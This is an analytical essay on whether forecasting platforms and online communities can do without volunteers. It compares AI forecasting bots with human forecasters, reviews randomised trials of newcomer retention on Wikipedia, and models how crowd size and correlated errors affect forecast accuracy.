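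The interval also narrowed, although the number of questions was about the same. This implies that scores varied less than half as much from question to question, so the two teams' forecasts had become much more similar. Better bots would produce that result, and so would Pros who had started to consult the same models. Metaculus says that Pros do use language models, so the comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

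The Pros still outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, though the bots' wins were often by larger margins. In a ranking of individuals, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. But the leading bots ran mainly on versions of GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the result probably understates what bots could do by the end of 2026.

People had a larger lead over models in the October 2025 results of ForecastBench, a separate test from the Forecasting Research Institute. A summary of the field by Metaculus (2026) lists Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The typical member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd in about a year. At the institute's estimated rate of improvement, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin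 of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

### Why questions with known answers can mislead

FutureEval and ForecastBench use questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so researchers have to wait for results. A faster method is to give a model old questions and ask what it would have forecast at the time. Several claims that AI already matches superforecasters are based on this method.

A model asked to forecast a past event may have learned the outcome in training, especially if its developer is vague about when its training data ends. If it can search the web, it may find an article that has an old date but includes updates made after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, because models told to do this still forecast much better than they do when they really don't know the outcome.

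Even a small leak can decide a close comparison between AI and human forecasters. AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on resolved ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better), but its developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a system was exactly as good as the superforecasters but found the answer to 3% of the questions, its score would fall to 0.97 × 0.111 = 0.108, enough to account for the whole reported advantage. The share of questions affected could be higher than the share of search results, since a system runs many searches per question, or lower, since many leaks reveal nothing useful.

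Another system scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved questions, beating the Metaculus crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after its developers adjusted its probabilities to correct for over- or underconfidence. It scored 0.0999 without the adjustment, and the developers didn't adjust the crowd's forecasts in the same way. An outside researcher could not reproduce the win on other questions. Metaculus runs a live test and so has an interest in promoting them, but its criticism seems right.

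### Forecasters have not obviously left

Good bots do not seem to have discouraged people from entering the Metaculus Cup, a regular tournament for human forecasters that is also open to bots. The summer and fall 2025 Cups had 551 and 539 entrants, and the spring 2026 Cup had 1,130, although a Metaculus bot placed in the top 7% each time.

Twice as many people tried the Cup, but the number who answered more than three quarters of the questions stayed about the same, at 51, then 42, then 54. These counts are for one tournament and can't show whether the same people came back each time. Still, they show no decline like Stack Overflow's.

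People may still have reasons to forecast after bots become better at it. Chess players kept playing after computers beat the world champion, and many forecasters enjoy the competition or want to understand the news. People who forecast mainly to be useful have more reason to stop.

### Markets, professional work and jobs

On a real-money prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and the price is 60 cents. She can buy 1,000 contracts for $600, with an expected profit of $100 before fees and a 30% chance of losing the $600. The same forecast on Metaculus usually earns her only points.

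Markets reward people who disagree with the general view and turn out to be right, and these are the forecasters a volunteer platform can least afford to lose. The public still sees the price after they move, so not all of their work is lost. But a trader with a good argument has a reason to keep it quiet until she has finished buying, whereas Metaculus forecasters often explain themselves in the comments. Markets also favour events that many people want to bet on. Metaculus complains that they are leaning towards sports, and a state health department's planning questions would probably attract few traders. (Metaculus competes with the markets for forecasters.)

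None of this shows that volunteers have moved. If a market grew while a volunteer platform shrank, something else might explain both changes, such as the end of an election. The Stack Overflow study suggests a test. Some countries block real-money markets, so a researcher could compare forecasters there with forecasters elsewhere, before and after a large market opened. If money draws people away, volunteer forecasting should fall more where betting is allowed.

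At least some moves into professional forecasting are documented, such as RAND's hiring of six top forecasters. Metaculus recruits its Pros from its own users, and these Pros may keep forecasting there. Six or ten people are a sizeable share of the 50 or so forecasters who answer nearly every question, though a tiny share of a thousand entrants.

Building forecasting bots is a newer alternative to forecasting by hand. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists $175,000 a year in prizes for bot makers, and hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026. A forecaster who switches to working on a bot would look like a lost volunteer in the participation records, though she still contributes to the same platform.

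For authors on alignment forums, the main paid alternative is a job at an AI company. Taking one could lead them to post less, because they have less free time or their employer restricts what they publish, but it could also lead them to post more if the job gives them research to post about. A few well-known authors who stopped posting after being hired would not show that the job was the cause, because authors also stop without changing jobs. A better test would take everyone who posted regularly in a given year, use public profiles to identify who later joined an AI company, and compare how much the two groups posted before and after.

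### Does it matter if bots take over?

The spring results and the low cost of bots make a strong case that platforms can do without volunteer forecasters for short-term questions about the news. The top prize-winning bots of fall 2025 cost about $1.40 a question to run, so a team of ten would cost around $14 a question. The case is weaker when we consider what the bots depend on.

Bots search the web and may find crowd forecasts and market prices for the same events, so part of their accuracy could come from the people they are supposed to replace. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts, so the bots could not have copied those. It also found that a bot whose instructions it had tuned to match the crowd forecast did worse on live questions than the untuned version, scoring 2.76 points against 4.71. This is some evidence that good bots do more than imitate, but it doesn't show how well they would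 do without human forecasts. Someone could test that by running the same bot twice on each question, once with all forecasting sites and markets blocked.

Bots also need people to supply questions. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Metaculus voided 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, so somebody has to judge whether even carefully prepared questions still make sense. AI may take over more of this work, but a good forecasting score doesn't prove that it can supply or judge questions.

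The same dependence exists in programming. Models learned partly from Stack Overflow, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that its decline will leave less public data for training new models. Conversations with a chatbot belong to the company that runs it, so what people learn there doesn't reach everyone else. Models can get some of what they need from official documentation or by running code, but documentation often leaves out the problems people ask about.

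Bots are also less independent of each other than they look. In the spring 2026 survey of bot makers, all ten of the highest-placed respondents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4, so their bots may share many of the same mistakes. Combining more than about ten bots made the forecasts worse, mainly because the additional bots were weaker.

This is a particular problem when the questions are about AI companies. One question in the spring tournament was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public, and most of the best bots used OpenAI's models to answer it. An outside check on a company is less useful if it runs on that company's product, even when nobody tries to bias the result. A platform can reduce the risk by combining forecasts from rival companies' models. Scoring also helps, since forecasts that were too optimistic about a model's maker would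 lose points when such questions resolved.

These safeguards work for questions that resolve often and soon. They help little with a forecast about whether a new kind of AI will be controllable in 2040, and not at all with a forum post that criticises a company's safety plan, because nobody will ever score the post. Readers have to judge it by its reasoning, and they have good reason to want critics who don't rely on the company's model to do that reasoning. Losing forum authors would therefore probably do more harm than losing the same number of forecasters.

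Unpaid work is also how many experts get their start. SmarterArticles points out that most experts on Stack Exchange began by asking basic questions. Metaculus can choose good Pros because hundreds of people have already forecast long enough to build a track record. If everyone left the forecasting to bots, there would soon be no track records to use in choosing Pros, and no people able to tell when the bots were wrong.

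Employers could train forecasters themselves, but it would be slow and expensive. A trainee could learn a lot by comparing her forecasts with a good bot's, but people, like models, may remember the outcomes of old questions, so she would need to practise on live ones and wait months for them to resolve. Many trainees might also quit. In the spring 2026 Cup, about one entrant in 21 answered more than three quarters of the questions. At similar odds, an employer would have to pay 21 beginners to find one who kept going, without yet knowing whether that person was any good.

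## Does better treatment make newcomers stay?

The effect of treating newcomers better should depend on why people leave. If rejection drives newcomers away, gentler treatment should keep more of them. It should change little if most of the people rejected were about to leave anyway. And if weak contributions drive good members out, making it easier to join could do harm.

### What random assignment adds

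Newcomers whose work is reverted can be less likely to stay even if reverts have no effect on retention. Suppose 1,000 people join a site, half of them committed and half casual, and 40% of the committed and 10% of the casual newcomers stay regardless of how they are treated. Casual newcomers are more careless, so editors revert the work of 30% of them but only 10% of the committed. Of the 200 people whose work is reverted, 35 stay (17.5%), compared with 215 of the other 800 (about 27%). Retention differs by about nine points because the reverted group has a larger share of casual newcomers.

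If a coin flip determines who gets a friendly message, about half the people in each group will be committed. Without any effect from the message, each group would then keep about 25% of its people. If the group that got the message keeps clearly more, the message is the likely cause. This method doesn't require measuring anyone's commitment.

The estimated effect of MoodBar, a Wikipedia feedback tool, depended heavily on which newcomers were compared. The tool let newcomers say how their editing was going and get a reply from an experienced editor. In *MoodBar*, Ciampaglia and Taraborelli (2014) found that people who sent feedback and got a useful answer were about eight times as likely to stay as people who sent none. But when the researchers compared everyone who had access to the tool with people who had registered just before or after, the gain was small. Few newcomers used MoodBar,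 which diluted its effect, and those who did were probably keener to begin with.

Selection can also make help look harmful. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers* (2023) examined open-source tasks that maintainers had marked as suitable for beginners. When an expert got involved, newcomers were more likely to finish the task but less likely to contribute again. This is probably because experts step in when a newcomer is struggling, rather than because their help puts people off.

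### Invitations, welcomes and mentors

The Teahouse is a page on English Wikipedia where experienced editors answer newcomers' questions promptly and politely. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) described the pilot and its early results. The first studies compared invited newcomers who visited with those who chose not to, so they had the same problem as the eightfold figure for MoodBar.

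In *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) reported that newcomers invited to the Teahouse stayed at a higher rate than a randomly chosen control group. The project's Meta-Wiki page, *Research:Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015), gives the design and preliminary results. Over 71 days from October 2014, the team found 14,766 people who had registered in the previous 48 hours, had made at least five edits, and had no serious warnings. It invited 11,674 of them and left a random 3,092 uninvited. The comparison counted all invited newcomers, even those who never visited the Teahouse.

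Invited newcomers were at least 10% more likely to make an edit three to four weeks later, and at least 10% more likely to make five or more edits between two and six months later. These are relative gains; the absolute gains, estimated from the group sizes and test statistics, were at most about one and a half percentage points.

Even that may be luck. The team ran six tests, using two thresholds in each of three periods, and two passed the usual 5% standard (p = 0.048 and 0.031). The standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The team replied on Meta-Wiki that three of the other four results came close to the 5% standard and were in the same direction. This is only mildly reassuring, because all six tests used the same people, and someone who makes five edits in a period also counts as making one.

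The doubt about the Teahouse comes from a larger trial of something similar. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) reports an experiment with 57,084 new accounts on French Wikipedia. A prewritten welcome message had no significant effect on whether people edited within a week or on how much time they contributed. Adding an offer of personal help made no significant difference either.

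The Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial in the form of a game, was also disappointing. Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports a randomised trial with 1,967 accounts, which found that players loved the game but that it did not affect how much they contributed afterwards. The team invited 1,751 of the accounts to play, leaving only 216 for comparison, and 386 people played. If about 20% of newcomers would stay without the game, a control group that small gives a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a gain the size of the Teahouse's.

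Wikipedia's Newcomer Homepage gives new editors suggested tasks, help and a mentor. In early 2021, Warncke-Wang and colleagues randomly gave it to about 80% of 244,060 new accounts on 27 non-English Wikipedias. It raised the share who made a useful edit within a day from about 23.1% to 23.7%. It did not significantly change how many came back within two weeks, how many useful edits they made, or what share of their edits other editors reverted.

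The small gain in first edits came from people who needed prompting. Among those who said they had signed up to read and had never edited, the modelled rate rose from 3.8% to nearly 6%. But people who registered in the middle of an edit became slightly less likely to finish it because the invitation distracted them, so the team has since changed the page to wait until they are done. Newcomers who took up the suggested tasks made fewer other edits, so much of the suggested work replaced work they would have done anyway.

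The trial found no effect on retention, but a small gain is still possible. If 22% of newcomers who make a first edit would normally return, the margin of error allows a gain of about 1.5 percentage points, as large as the Teahouse's, but not much more. Bayer (2024) points out in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors* that an earlier trial on four Wikipedias had found that the suggested tasks increased retention. The larger trial did not confirm this.

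The largest recent study concerns the Homepage's mentors, whom the 2021 trial did not evaluate. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship*, followed 34,073 newcomers to English Wikipedia who had asked their mentor a question between 2021 and 2026. About a quarter never got a reply. Of those who got one, 22% edited an article in the next 14 days, compared with an estimated 20% of similar newcomers who got no reply. The 1.8-point gain shrinks by about half if both groups' 14 days start at the same moment.

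The study did not randomise replies. The researchers matched people on 164 characteristics, including their editing history and the text of their question, but mentors may still ignore questions that seem hopeless for reasons those characteristics don't capture. The software does assign mentors at random, so newcomers whose mentor usually replies should resemble newcomers whose mentor seldom does. Comparing those two groups would avoid most of the bias from mentors choosing which questions to answer.

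The gain that followed a reply was 3.4 points for newcomers who had asked about rules and 2.4 points for those with a specific how-to question. Replies had no detectable effect on newcomers who didn't know what to work on. The Homepage's suggested tasks were designed for this group, but those tasks didn't make newcomers more likely to stay either.

### Awards and thanks

The best evidence that recognition keeps newcomers comes from German Wikipedia. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with respected editors to create an award called the Edelweiss. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, software picked out new editors who had made at least two contributions, the first and last at least five days apart. People then checked about 500 accounts by hand and removed vandals, advertisers and duplicates. Of the roughly 370 editors who remained,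 150 chosen at random got a message with a picture of the award and a place on a public list of winners. The award carried no money, and since most editors use pseudonyms, it was no use on a CV.

In the month after the award, 42% of the winners were active, compared with 35% of the others. Some of this was people saying thank you. Leaving out edits to the award's page and to people's own pages reduces the gap to five points, and counting only edits to articles reduces it to four. The gap then narrowed but lasted about a year:

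| Three-month period after the award | Winners active | Others active | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 47% | 0.002 |
| Second | 34% | 31% | 0.032 |
| Third | 27% | 24% | 0.031 |
| Fourth | 26% | 23% | 0.037 |
| Fifth | 21% | 20% | 0.221 |

Winners were also more likely to do work that sustains the community. In the first month, 19% of them took part in discussions on talk pages, compared with 13% of the others, and 8% helped with policies and administration, compared with 6%. Because the winners were chosen at random, this is evidence that commitment to Wikipedia is not simply innate.

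Gallus cautioned against reading too much into a single surprising experiment. If only one in twenty such ideas works, a result that just passes the 5% significance threshold has about an even chance of being true. Those odds are too pessimistic for the first month, when the result was far stronger than the threshold requires, but the warning is fair for the later periods.

Thanking people may help too. Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn't just for Turkey Day* (2020) describes a Cornell University experiment with 15,558 newcomers and experienced editors on the Arabic, German, Polish and Persian Wikipedias. The researchers asked volunteers to thank a random half of them with the site's "thanks" button. Two-week retention rose by two percentage points on average, and from 11% to 13% on Arabic Wikipedia. People who received thanks also sent 43% more thanks. The researchers found no effect on how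 much time people contributed over six weeks, so thanks may bring people back without leading them to do much more work.

Awards to established editors had a much larger measured effect, though on a different outcome. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave "barnstars", which any Wikipedia editor can award to another, to a random subset of the most productive 1% of contributors. The award increased their productivity by 60%. Later work by the same researchers suggested that such rewards could backfire on people not yet part of the core. Gallus's trial partly tested that warning, and her newcomers responded well.

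The trials that worked were limited to people who had already shown some commitment. The Teahouse invited people who had made five edits within two days, and the Edelweiss went to people who had come back after at least five edits. The French welcome messages and the Homepage went to new accounts in general, most of which belonged to people who would never have become editors. Warncke-Wang and colleagues made a similar point about the Teahouse and the awards. A community with little time for newcomers would therefore do better to spend it on those who return for a second visit.

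These trials do not fully test the claim that rejection drives people away, because they added encouragement and left the rejections alone. On the Homepage, newcomers had just as large a share of their edits reverted as before. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic* (Geiger and colleagues, 2012) came closer by testing different wordings of the prewritten messages that editors send when they reject a newcomer's work. The best wording depended on why the person had joined. A direct test would randomly select some of newcomers' flawed but well-meant edits to be repaired instead of removed, then count how many of those newcomers stayed.

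The measured gains are also small compared with the losses that prompted this work. On English Wikipedia, the share of well-meaning newcomers who kept editing had fallen by about 14 points in one year, and the Teahouse's gain was a tenth of that. Either the encouragement was too weak to make up for the rejection, or most of the fall had another cause.

### What three percentage points are worth

The formula for the size of a core shows what a gain like Gallus's could mean in practice. In the earlier example, 200 newcomers arrived each month, 2% of them joined the core, 4% of the core left, and the core settled at 100 people. In the fourth period after the award, 26% of winners were active compared with 23% of the others, a relative gain of 13%. If the share who join the core rises in the same proportion, from 2% to 2.26%, the core settles at

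200 × 0.0226 ÷ 0.04 = 113 people.

About five of the extra 13 would be in place after a year and eight after two. Given the margin of error in Gallus's figures, the total could be anywhere from one extra person to about 25. The calculation probably overstates the benefit, because one edit in three months was enough to count as active, and people who stay because of an award may be less devoted than those who would have stayed without it.

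A 13% gain is worth having but would not make up for a large fall in arrivals. New registrations on Wikipedia fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025. The same fall would shrink the core in the example from 100 to 64, and the award would raise it only to 72.

It would take little time, though. If checking an account takes two minutes, checking 500 takes about 17 hours. Each month's 150 awards produced about 4.5 extra people who were still active a year later, so that is less than four hours of checking per extra person. But those hours come from core members. *Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2020) describes a survey in which editors who spent more time mentoring or watching for vandalism reported feeling more drained than others. The same researchers had hoped that sending thanks would lift experienced editors' spirits, but a randomised trial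 found no significant effect.

Rewarding the core might do more. If 100 core members each did 13% more work, they would match the output of 113, with no newcomers to train. Restivo and van de Rijt measured an increase more than four times as large among top editors who received a barnstar. But the boost from one barnstar may well fade, and asking more of overworked people could make them leave sooner.

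### Barriers keep out good work too

Many communities do the opposite and make it harder to take part. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 Fandom wikis that suddenly began requiring an account to edit. The requirement was not randomly assigned, but its abrupt start allowed a comparison of contributions before and after.

The account requirement stopped a large share of the bad edits, as intended. But it stopped many more good edits than bad, because most edits had been good. In early results presented in 2015, Hill and Shaw reported that good contributions fell by 20–40%, according to Meta-Wiki's *Research:Value of IP Editing*. The number of new accounts rose only slightly, so most of the people the wikis turned away did not sign up.

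An example with invented figures shows why this is easy to miss. A wiki gets 1,000 edits a month, 850 good and 150 bad. A barrier stops 30% of the good edits and 60% of the bad. The wiki loses 255 good edits and 90 bad ones, yet the share of good edits rises from 85% to 91%. Moderators notice that the wiki is cleaner and that they have less work, but they can't see the good edits that people would have made without the barrier.

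People who already had accounts also contributed less, though the rule didn't change what they had to do. Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, a summary of the study, suggests that edits by people without accounts, which were often poor, had been prompting members to contribute. For example, a member who comes to fix a stranger's clumsy paragraph may stay to improve the rest of the page. The drop in members' activity is some evidence against the argument that weak contributions drive good members away, since it coincided with a drop in weak contributions.

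Some of the fall may have another cause, because wikis choose when to require accounts and may do so during a burst of vandalism or a quarrel. Members would then have been unusually busy repairing damage just before the change, and some of the later fall would be a return to normal. But that would explain a fall in repairs better than a fall in good edits from outsiders. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, got a similar result when it merely asked people to register before editing. Registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished their edits. When the page made it clearer that people could continue without an account, productivity fell by 15%.

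These findings carry over poorly to a forum where most submissions are bad. If the same barrier faced 1,000 submissions of which only 100 were good, it would stop 540 bad ones and 30 good ones, and many moderators would accept that. LessWrong's moderators also read submissions, whereas an account requirement stops careful and careless strangers alike. The wiki findings still show that moderators should count the good contributions a rule keeps out before they judge it by how much cleaner the site looks.

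### Forecasting platforms and forums

Metaculus has offered tutorials and tournaments for beginners, but there appears to be no published controlled test of whether either makes people stay. A high return rate among those who finish a tutorial would be weak evidence, for the same reason as the eightfold figure for MoodBar. People in a beginners' tournament start together, and researchers have tested the effect of starting as a group elsewhere. *Effects of Collective Socialization on Newcomers' Response to Feedback in Online Communities* (Tausczik, Farzan and colleagues, 2018) reports two randomised experiments with people editing Wikipedia articles, which found that joining as a group changed how newcomers responded to feedback. Forecasters get a lot of feedback through their scores, so it is worth testing whether starting as a group helps them stay.

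The Good Judgment Project came closest to running an experiment on whether better treatment makes newcomers stay. The academic team recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned people to receive a short training course or none, and to work alone or in teams. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy, the outcome the sponsors wanted to study. The project also paid participants a modest amount for completing a season, so even a low drop-out rate would be a poor guide to retention on a site where most people earn only points.

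Drop-out can also distort the accuracy results of any such trial. Suppose ten forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.20, and the two worst, at 0.30 each, find the training tedious and quit. The other eight average 0.175, so the trained group looks 12.5% more accurate although nobody has learned anything. The simplest check is to compare how many people left each group, which would also show whether training or teammates help people stay.

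A forecasting platform would struggle to find enough people for its own trial. The spring 2026 Metaculus Cup had 1,130 entrants. If 20% of them would normally return for the next Cup, a trial that gave half of them extra support would have a good chance of detecting a gain only if it were about seven percentage points or more. Detecting a gain of three points would take almost 6,000 people, or at least five Cups of that size. Small platforms would have to pool several seasons or run the same trial together.

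There seems to be no controlled test of what the personal notes on LessWrong's rejections achieve, though forums have plenty of rejected newcomers to study. The moderators could add notes for a random half of the rejected authors whose posts showed some promise, then count how many in each half had a post accepted within six months. Counting accepted posts would be better than counting only how many authors came back, because the moderators don't want more submissions from people who ignore the advice. If the notes made no difference, the moderators could stop writing them.

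Another approach is to change how existing members behave. Kai-Lung Hui and colleagues studied how to get members to help newcomers settle in, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) presents as a way to improve newcomers' retention and performance. The researchers begin by noting that members do not always follow rules telling them to be kind to newcomers. On a forum, how members behave could matter more than anything the moderators write, since a new author whose first post passes moderation will hear mostly from other members.

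## How many forecasters does a good forecast need?

A forecasting platform should worry about losing people only if its forecasts would become less accurate without them. A community's fragility is how far its useful output falls when it loses a given share of its contributors or its money. If 50 forecasters do nearly as well as 500, a platform is not very fragile, and most of its members could leave before users noticed. Whether a smaller group does nearly as well depends mainly on how many people answer each question and how often they are wrong in the same direction.

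### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose an ideal forecaster who knew everything public would put the probability of an event at 60%. One person says 75%, which is 15 points too high, and another says 50%, which is 10 points too low. Their average is 62.5%, only 2.5 points too high, because their errors mostly cancel.

We can estimate how much the errors of n people will cancel by assuming that their errors average zero over many questions, that each person's squared error averages v, and that any two people's errors have correlation r. When r = 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r = 1, everyone makes the same error.

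The error of the average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n squared errors, which average v each, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average r × v each. Dividing by n² gives

expected squared error = [n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] ÷ n² = v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

The term (1 − r)/n comes from errors that people make separately, such as misreading a date, and it halves when the crowd doubles. The term r doesn't contain n, so adding forecasters doesn't shrink it. If everyone relied on the same misleading news story, averaging in another thousand readers of that story would leave the shared error unchanged.

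With v = 0.04, a typical error is 20 percentage points. If r = 0.5, the crowd's squared error stays above 0.02 however many forecasters it has. It is 0.0202 with 100 forecasters, 0.021 with 20 and 0.024 with five. Going from 100 to 20 raises the squared error by about 4%, and going from 20 to five raises it by about 14%.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with shared errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the example, n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasters. When r is 0.5, 100 forecasters are worth 1.98 independent ones and five are worth 1.67.

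The formula is for a plain average, but Metaculus takes a median. A median cancels separate errors somewhat less efficiently when they follow a bell curve, and it does no better with shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, point out that if everyone's estimate is too high by the same amount, so are the mean, the median and any average that trims the extremes. They measured an extreme case, in which language models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from the same model were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

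### A more varied crowd has more to lose

The value of r matters a great deal, but nobody has a good estimate of it for a volunteer platform. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) cites earlier research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models from different companies on 568 Metaculus questions. These correlations measure errors against what happened, so a real surprise counts as an error that everyone shares. They would probably be lower if errors were measured against an ideal forecaster, as in the formula.

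The table gives the expected squared error for three values of r, with v still at 0.04.

| Correlation between errors | 100 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 5 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0083 | 0.0096 | 0.0144 |
| 0.5 | 0.0202 | 0.0210 | 0.0240 |
| 0.77 | 0.0309 | 0.0313 | 0.0326 |

The crowd with r = 0.2 is the most accurate at every size, but its accuracy also falls the most when people leave. Its error rises by 15% when it shrinks from 100 to 20 members, and by another 50% when it shrinks from 20 to five. A crowd whose members all think alike can lose most of them with little effect on its accuracy, because the extra members added little information.

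A platform can also become less accurate without losing any forecasters if their errors become more correlated. If 100 forecasters with r = 0.2 all began consulting the same chatbot and r rose to 0.5, their squared error would rise from 0.0083 to 0.0202. That is worse than losing 95 of them, unless the chatbot also made each person more accurate. Spiro tested for this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd had moved towards what the models would have said, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

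### Five hundred people and a thousand questions

A platform with many members may still get few forecasts on each question. Suppose 500 forecasters each answer 20 of a platform's 1,000 questions. Each question then gets ten forecasts on average, or five if half the members leave. With r = 0.5, that loss raises the squared error from 0.022 to 0.024, or about 9%. If all 500 had answered every question, losing half of them would have raised it by 0.2%.

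Real platforms do worse than this, because people crowd onto some questions and neglect others. If half the questions have 18 forecasters and half have two, the average is still ten per question, but the average squared error becomes 0.0256. If every question then loses exactly half its forecasters, the error rises 22%, to 0.0311. If half the forecasters instead leave at random, about a quarter of the two-person questions, or 125 in all, end up with no forecast.

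Most members also answer far fewer than 20 questions. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) puts the Metaculus community at about 15,000 people, but the tournament it analyses had 39 participants after the researchers removed some unusable forecasts. Half of the 39 had made three forecasts or fewer. On PredictionBook, an older public site, 76 of 1,846 users made 68% of the forecasts. One person made 34% of all forecast updates, and three people made 51%.

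### Accuracy and crowd size on Metaculus

Metaculus's records offer a rough check on the formula. On 626 yes-or-no questions with less than a year to run, each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower. The scores are for the crowd forecast a quarter of the way through each question, before late news had made many of the answers obvious. The margin of error runs from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, so the pattern could be due to chance.

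Popular questions could also score better because of what they ask. If people like to forecast things that are nearly certain, popular questions will have good scores whatever the size of the crowd. When an analyst drew equally large samples of forecasts from popular and less popular questions, the popular ones still scored better. Nearly all of that difference disappeared after the analyst removed questions with a crowd forecast close to 0% or 100%.

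Following the same questions as they gain forecasters avoids this problem. The middle column below shows the average Brier score on 163 questions when each reached a given number of forecasters.

| Forecasters so far | Brier score | Excess over 32 forecasters | Excess the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.057 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.232 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
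| 16 | 0.193 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| 32 | 0.179 | – | – |

The last column relies on the fact that a platform can measure v × (1 − r) while a question is still open. This quantity is the variance of people's forecasts on the same question, and dividing it by n gives the part of the error that shrinks as the crowd grows. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts typically spanned about 21 percentage points, which implies a variance of about 0.024 if forecasts follow a bell curve. The worked example uses 0.02, so its numbers are realistic.

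The measured gains are at least five times as large as the predicted ones. A few wild forecasts would make the true variance larger than this estimate, but the main reason for the gap is probably time. The 32nd forecaster arrives later than the eighth and may have read news published in between. Chance also matters, since on a smaller set of 30 very popular questions, the score got worse, from 0.178 with 16 forecasters to 0.193 with 32.

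To separate the effect of crowd size from the choice of question, *More Is Probably More* (nikos, 2023) used Metaculus questions that had at least 150 forecasters early on. For each question, it drew 5,000 random samples of a given size, calculated the crowd forecast from each sample, and averaged the scores. Larger samples did better, and the gain from increasing the crowd from 100 to 200 people looked nearly as large in relative terms as the gain from 10 to 20. According to the formula, the gain from 100 to 200 should be about a tenth as large.

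Timing is again the likely explanation, because a small sample often misses the newest forecasts, which are usually the best informed, while a large one nearly always includes some. nikos acknowledged this and thought the method probably exaggerated the benefit of a larger crowd. The scores also became much more consistent from sample to sample as the crowd grew to about 30 people, but adding more people after that made little difference to consistency.

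For a short-term question, ten people are enough for a usable forecast and 30 for a dependable one. A crowd of several hundred still helps, mostly because it is more likely to include someone who has seen the latest news.

### The best few against the whole crowd

If a handful of experts could match the crowd, a platform could lose everyone else without its forecasts getting worse. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For every question, the employee ranked the forecasters by a reputation score based only on earlier results, then recalculated the crowd forecast using just the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and again using everyone else.

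The top five forecasters did worse than everyone else combined. A top group of 20 or more beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no top group did on questions with more than 200. The full crowd did about as well as any top group, or better. It also beat the crowd without its best forecasters at every size.

Surprisingly, removing the lowest-ranked forecasters made the crowd's forecasts slightly worse. New members start with a reputation just below average, so many of the "worst" forecasters may have been new. If so, the result would help justify the effort of keeping newcomers.

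Skill still mattered in small groups, since ten people drawn at random did much worse than the top ten. But the top forecasters had answered at different times, some of them weeks earlier, and nobody had asked them to keep their forecasts current, so a paid panel that met every week would probably do better. The reputation score also rewarded participation, not just accuracy, and only 27 questions in the comparison had 600 or more forecasters. Metaculus's weighted forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, beat the simple crowd forecast in most of the comparisons. It therefore seems best to give skilled forecasters extra weight in a crowd rather than replace the crowd with them.

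### When the wrong people leave

The formula treats forecasters as interchangeable, so it gives the same result whether a community loses a random half of them or the better half. The prediction site DAGGRE had thousands of participants, but most of its value came from a few dozen of them, according to *Wanted*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post adds that the most useful contributions were recent ones from people who contributed often.

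Dissenters are valuable for a different reason, which is that their errors can differ from everyone else's. Imagine ten equally accurate forecasters (v = 0.04), nine of whom have errors with a correlation of 0.5, while the tenth's errors are unrelated to anyone else's. The squared error of their average is 0.0184. If one of the nine leaves, it barely changes, to 0.0183. If the tenth leaves, it rises by 21%, to 0.0222. The loss would be somewhat smaller on Metaculus, because a median limits how far one person can move the result. More generally, *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* argues that the ideal weighting favours people who are accurate and whose errors differ from the crowd's. Someone who always argues with the majority may also enjoy taking part the least, and a platform that tracks only its total membership would not notice the loss.

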